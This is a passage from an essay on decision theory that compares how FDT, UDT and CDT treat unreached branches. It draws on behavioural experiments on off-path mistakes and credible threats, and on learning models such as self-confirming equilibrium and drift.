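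The program also depends on a disputed choice about when to measure payoff. In the Newcomb game, it copies agents according to their earnings over 100 rounds, including rounds in which the predictor left box B empty. Topper mentions that opponents of FDT ask why anyone should try to make a bad situation less likely once they are already in it. They can accept his population counts and still say that an agent facing two full boxes gives up 1,000 by taking only one.

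### Scoring a theory's advice over many problems

A branch that nobody reaches in one problem may be reached in a similar one. No visitor enters the side room if the door works, but visitors to a building with a faulty door sometimes do. Since a decision theory is a general rule, we might score its advice over a class of such buildings. Greene suggests something like this for agents with limited time and ability, judging theories by a weighted average of their success over a set of problems.

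This can break the tie only if we can learn something about a theory's advice in one building from its advice in another. Suppose a rule is to take the $1,000 if the door might fail, and to leave it for $1 if the door can't fail. Its followers take the $1,000 in buildings with faulty doors and never enter the room in buildings with perfect doors, so their average payoff over all the buildings is the same as under a rule of always taking the money. UDT allows both rules, and scoring them over this class gives no reason to prefer either.

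The average would differ if the class included Hammond's tree that begins with the visitor already in the room, because his consistency condition would make the first rule leave the money in that case too. But someone who accepts that condition already has a reason to reject the rule, so they don't need the average.

The visitor might also be unable to tell the buildings apart, so one instruction has to cover them all. If some of the doors fail, this breaks the tie, but only because the visitor is then in the same position as someone facing a single faulty door.

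When different theories do better in different problems, the weights on those problems can decide the ranking. Suppose a share m of the buildings have a perfect predictor at the entrance, and in the rest every visitor starts in the side room. As before, leaving the $1,000 pays $1.

Average for always taking = $1,000

Average for always leaving = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $1

Always leaving is better if m is above about 0.1%. Two people who agree about what happens in every building can therefore rank these rules differently if one expects more predictors than the other. A third rule, which leaves the money only if there is a predictor, does at least as well as either for any m. UDT and FDT recommend this rule, so they don't need weights in this class.

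A defender of the local standard can add other problems to the class. In the game with $1 or $100, for example, they could count the situation of an agent who has just found $1 as a separate problem. Taking the $1 is better by $1 in that problem and worse by $97.01 in the game as a whole, so it has the better average only if the first problem has more than 97.01 times the weight of the second. Someone who measures payoff in advance will object that this counts the first problem twice, since it is already part of the second, while someone who measures payoff after the agent looks will say that it is a separate decision. Their disagreement about when to measure payoff therefore leads them to disagree about which problems belong in the class.

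One proposal is to put agents who follow each theory in a simulated world full of predictors, drivers and police interrogators and see which agents do best. The objection is that whoever builds the world decides how often each problem comes up. Frequent counterfactual muggings would make FDT agents richer than CDT agents, while many cases like Schwarz's, in which a man who follows FDT has children who make him miserable, would favour CDT.

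We could take the weights from how often people face each problem. A situation that nobody faces would then have no weight, and the commuter's two train plans would still tie if nobody ever drove to a full car park. If we also count problems that nobody faces, we can't learn from experience how much each should weigh. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem, and he would call an act rational if the theory that does best in the problem at hand recommends it. We would then need no weights, but a theory's advice in one problem wouldn't count for or against it in another.

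## What experiments and learning models show about unreached branches

Researchers can observe what people do in a branch that their plan rules out, because people sometimes reach one by mistake. Selten's test treats each mistake as a random slip, unrelated to what the person does next. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, quote the usual textbook defence of this idea, that an unexpected move is an "extremely unlikely 'mistake' that is unlikely to occur again". They ran two experiments to test whether real mistakes fit this description and whether other people expect them to.

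### Mistakes in choosing between two sums of money

In most games it is hard to tell whether a surprising move is a mistake, because the player may care about fairness or want to help the other player. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between sums of money for themselves. They recruited 225 adults in Britain through the online research platform Prolific. In the first nine rounds, each participant saw a box with two balls marked with amounts and picked one ball. The smaller amount was £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the larger was £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20 more. In another 27 rounds, participants chose between two such boxes and then picked a ball from the chosen box. They received £2.55 plus the amount on the ball they had picked in one randomly selected round.

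The best plan is to choose the box with the largest amount and take that amount. Someone following this plan never chooses the other box, but choosing it would lead to another easy choice between two sums.

For each pair of boxes, a separate group of 225 people predicted which box a participant would choose and, for each box, which ball someone who had chosen it would take. The more accurate a randomly selected prediction was, the better their chance of winning £3.

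| Choice | Share who chose worse | Share that others predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, when there is only one box | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Box, when there are two | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Ball, after choosing the better box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Ball, after choosing the worse box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

After an off-path move, the rate of mistakes was 10.3 percentage points higher than with a single box. Off-path moves are rare, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16 points. The increase was larger when the first mistake cost more. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate that choosing a box whose best ball was worth 10p less raised the later rate by about 2.5 points, while giving up £1 raised it by almost 23.

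### Why one mistake predicts another

Even when each person's mistakes are independent, one mistake can be evidence that the same person will make another. Suppose that nine people in ten never make mistakes and the tenth makes one a quarter of the time, at random. A person picked at random from this group has a 2.5% chance of making a mistake. But only the careless people make mistakes, so an observer who sees someone make one should put the chance of that person making another at 25%.

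The choices fit this explanation. Most participants never took the smaller amount. Those who took it more often in the first nine rounds were more likely to choose the worse box later (a correlation of 0.64) and to take the smaller amount from the box they had chosen (0.71). If people became more careful after a mistake, the differences between people outweighed that effect. Gonçalves and colleagues registered their main hypotheses about beliefs in advance, but not those about choices, so this result would benefit from a second experiment.

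Selten's assumption can therefore be right for a player whose error rate everyone knows, but it misleads someone who is watching a stranger. In the four-dollar game, player 2 gains by waiting only if player 1 is more likely than not to leave money behind again. A rate of 12.7% is well above the near-zero chance that independent slips imply, but far too low to justify waiting. People may make more mistakes in harder games than when choosing between two visible sums.

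Correlated mistakes can change the ranking of policies when one branch takes one mistake to reach and another takes two. If mistakes are independent and each has probability e, the branches have probabilities e and e², so the second becomes negligible relative to the first as e shrinks. But if only careless people make mistakes, and mistakes become rarer because there are fewer such people, each of whom still errs a quarter of the time, the second branch stays a quarter as likely as the first.

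For the policies A and B compared earlier, B wins if the second branch is more than a third as likely as the first. If slips are independent, A wins once they are rare enough. But if the slips come from careless people who err 40% of the time, B wins however few of those people there are. At the experiment's rate of 12.7%, A would still win.

### How observers interpret an off-path move

The observers expected too many mistakes everywhere, but too small a difference between people who had chosen the better box and people who had chosen the worse one. To measure how much they learned from the choice of box, Gonçalves and colleagues estimated this equation:

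ln(odds after the move) = β0 × ln(odds before) + β1 × ln(likelihood ratio)

The odds are those of later making the mistake of taking the smaller amount. The likelihood ratio is how common the first move is among people who go on to take the smaller amount, divided by how common it is among people who take the larger. β1 is 1 for an observer who uses all the information in the move and 0 for one who ignores it. The estimate was 0.107 for all first moves together and 0.09 for off-path moves alone. If a move should multiply the odds of a mistake by five, an observer with a β1 of 0.107 multiplies them by 1.19.

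Of the 225 observers, 29 (13%) gave the worse box no chance of being chosen in every round with two boxes. These observers, whom Gonçalves and colleagues call perfection believers, put the chance of a mistake at about 0.5% with a single box and 0.4% after an off-path move, much as subgame perfection would suggest. Their single-box estimates were more accurate than the average observer's. After an off-path move, they underestimated the chance of a mistake by 12 percentage points, while the average observer overestimated it by about 6.

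Some of this may reflect a lack of motivation. Someone who is certain that nobody chose a box may think no prediction about it will count, and so not try to get it right. Siniscalchi raised a similar concern about side payments that depend on branches the player considers impossible.

### Amounts that careful people never take

If one box holds balls worth £1.65 and £0.45 and another holds balls worth £1.55 and £0.95, someone who will take the more valuable ball should choose the first box, whatever the smaller amounts are. But Gonçalves and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people chose the worse box more often when its smaller amount was higher than the better box's. For each extra pound of this difference, the share choosing the worse box rose by about 9 percentage points.

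One explanation is that people were protecting themselves against taking the wrong ball later. In this example, the second box pays 10p less if they choose well and 50p more if they don't, so it is worth choosing only if they expect to take the wrong ball at least one time in six. In the first nine rounds, no box had a mistake rate above 4.44%. Most participants who chose the second box for this reason were therefore too cautious. Even so, amounts that almost nobody took influenced which box people opened.

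### Threats that cost two cents to carry out

The same thing happens between players. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had students play a series of games for money, once each. In two of the games, which resemble the entry game, the first player chooses between a safe move, which ends the game, and a risky one. After a risky move, the second player can punish the first, but doing so lowers both players' payoffs. Subgame perfection predicts that the second player won't punish and that the first player will therefore take the risk.

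In one of the games, the risky move reduces the second player's payoff, just as entry reduces the incumbent's. When punishing cost the second player 40 cents, 88% of first players took the risk and nobody punished them. Goeree and Holt then reduced the cost to 2 cents, which doesn't change the prediction. This time, about a third of the 25 first players chose the safe move, and about half of the second players who could punish did so.

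In the other game, the risky move helps both players if the second doesn't punish. When punishing was expensive, most first players took the risk and no second player punished. When it cost 2 cents, most first players chose the safe move, and only about a third of the pairs reached the outcome that subgame perfection predicts. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the other payoffs by five but kept the cost of punishing at 2 cents. This time 80% of first players chose the safe move, and 16% of pairs reached the predicted outcome. The payoffs that follow the risky move evidently deterred that 80%, although nobody in their pairs received any of those payoffs.

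In terms of the entry game, where f is the incumbent's payoff from fighting, subgame perfection makes the same prediction for every f below 1, but these students behaved as if it mattered how far below 1 f was.

The second players may have wanted to punish out of spite or resentment, and Goeree and Holt mention both motives. If punishing is worth more than 2 cents to them, the threat is credible once we count everything they care about, and the first player's caution is consistent with subgame perfection. This explanation works better for the game in which the risky move hurts the second player than for the one in which it helps.

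Gonçalves and colleagues ruled out such motives and still found that people make more mistakes when the mistakes cost them less. Each extra pound of difference in value between the two balls in a single box reduced mistakes by about 2 percentage points, but observers expected a reduction of about 10. If the first players in the threat games overestimated this effect in the same way, they would have worried more about a 2-cent punishment than the second players' mistakes alone justified.

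Another game from Goeree and Holt involves no punishment. A row player and a column player each choose L or H. They get $1.80 each if both choose H, $0.90 each if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. The column player can also choose S, which pays that player $0.40 for certain. A column player who wants the highest expected payoff never chooses S, because tossing a coin between L and H gives at least $0.45 on average whatever the row player does. The experimenters varied only the row player's payoff for choosing L when the column player chose S. When this payoff was zero, 96% of row players chose H, and both players chose H in 80% of pairs. When it was $4, those shares fell to 64% and 32%.

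Training in game theory doesn't seem to remove such departures. In McCabe and Smith's *A comparison of naïve and sophisticated subject behavior with game theoretic predictions*, advanced graduate students who had studied game theory made choices similar to those of undergraduates in a two-person game, and both groups departed substantially from subgame perfection. Players may also differ in how they reason. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2014), in *On the Beliefs off the Path*, estimated that 42.6% of play followed an equilibrium rule and that the rest followed simpler rules, under which players look at most two steps ahead.

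*Approximate Common Beliefs in Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Garcia-Galocha, Kovarik and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in June, that will compare subgame perfection with approximate equilibrium. Approximate equilibrium usually means that players may forgo small gains, so a standard that tolerated a loss of 2 cents would allow the second players' punishments.

### False beliefs that nobody corrects

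A first player who always stays safe never finds out how the second player would respond to the risk. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium to describe where learning can end up in such cases. In this equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one given that player's beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes while everyone follows their plans, but they may be false about unreached branches.

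Suppose a rival can enter a market every year. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the incumbent would always fight and a 20% chance that it would always accommodate. The rival loses 1 if the incumbent fights and gains 1 if it accommodates, so it expects to lose 0.6 from a year in the market and stays out. In fact the incumbent would accommodate. The rival misses a gain of 1 every year, and nothing it observes conflicts with its belief.

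The payoff of 1 differs from the amount t in a side room whose door never fails. Nobody gets either amount, but the rival could get the 1 by adopting another policy. Someone who counts only outcomes that some available policy would produce can therefore agree that the rival is missing something.

A patient rival might test its belief. It could enter for a year, leave for good if the incumbent fights, and stay for good if it doesn't. If a dollar next year is worth d dollars to the rival today, this plan is worth

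−0.8 + 0.2 ÷ (1 − d)

This is positive if d is above 0.75. In a companion paper, Fudenberg and Levine showed that if players are patient and play for long enough, they experiment enough for play to settle close to a Nash equilibrium. Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* accordingly treats shared beliefs as a conclusion that holds only in certain circumstances, and no longer as an assumption.

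With three players, false beliefs can sustain an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two firms earn $1 each from a joint venture. If either ends it, an arbitrator who doesn't know which firm did so awards $3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each firm thinks the arbitrator would favour the other, so both continue and never learn what the arbitrator would do. If they agreed on the probability p that the arbitrator would favour the first firm, that firm would continue only if p was at most 1/3, and the second only if p was at least 2/3, so no shared belief could keep both in the venture.

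### When selection hardly acts on a plan

The incumbent gets 2 whenever the rival stays out, whatever its plan, so firms have no payoff-based reason to copy one plan over another. In 1999, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied what happens when these plans also change for reasons unrelated to payoff, such as careless imitation or the arrival of newcomers. They called these changes drift and showed that even very weak drift can determine whether an outcome survives.

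A simple model of this kind has many rivals and incumbents. Let y be the share of incumbents that would fight. Rivals can't tell which incumbents would fight, so entering is worth 1 − 2y on average. If y is above one half, rivals stay out, except for a small share e that enters by mistake. Incumbents tend to copy more successful incumbents. Each year newcomers replace a small share δ of incumbents, and 80% of the newcomers plan to fight.

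Yearly change in y = δ × (0.8 − y) − e × (1 − f) × y × (1 − y)

The first part is drift and the second is selection. Selection works only through the few incumbents that actually face a rival, and it disappears if e is zero, whatever f is. Rivals go on staying out if drift outweighs selection when exactly half of the incumbents would fight:

0.3 × δ > 0.25 × e × (1 − f)

If δ and e are equal, this requires f to be above −0.2. At f = 0, the share of fighters settles at about 55% and rivals stay out. At f = −1, the share falls below one half, and rivals begin to enter on purpose. More incumbents then learn how much they lose by fighting, and nearly all of them end up accommodating. The value of f therefore determines which outcome survives, even though hardly anyone receives that payoff.

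Making δ and e a thousand times smaller slows the process but doesn't change the outcome, which depends on their ratio. If mistaken entry is twice as common as replacement, f has to be above 0.4 for rivals to stay out. The outcome also depends on the newcomers' plans. If only 40% of newcomers plan to fight, rivals end up entering for any f below 1.

When fighters are common enough to keep rivals out, incumbents get about 2 each instead of 1. But an incumbent gains nothing by being a fighter itself, because rivals respond to the share of fighters and can't see an individual's plan. In Topper's simulation, by contrast, FDT agents spread because their policies earned more in rounds they actually played.

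### From what people do to what they should do

Findings like these can change what a decision theory recommends without changing the theory. In the game where half of the second players spent 2 cents on punishing, a first player needs to know that proportion to estimate the expected payoff of the risky move, whether the player follows CDT or UDT.

Whether the evidence counts against independent trembles depends on how their defenders justify them. If they claim that trembles really are independent, the experiment with boxes counts against that claim for observers who don't know a player's error rate. If they use independence only as a convention for breaking ties, data can't refute it, but they still have to explain why we should use this convention instead of one with correlated trembles.

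The experiments also do not show that second players were irrational to punish, because the experimenters recorded money and not everything the players wanted. Gintis (2005) argues that experimental results challenge existing models without undermining the rational actor model. Punishing was a mistake by the local standard if a second player cared only about money, but it was her best choice if she enjoyed punishing enough.

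A plan's survival doesn't show that it is rational either. In the model with newcomers, plans to fight persist even though an incumbent that plans to fight never does better than one that would accommodate, and does worse whenever a rival enters. Someone who judges each choice at the point where it is made can accept that such plans survive and still call fighting irrational.

An experiment with a predictor would not resolve the main disagreement. Both sides already accept the average payoffs for the transparent box that holds $1 or $100, so neither side would learn anything new about whether to take the $1 from testing people with a real box.
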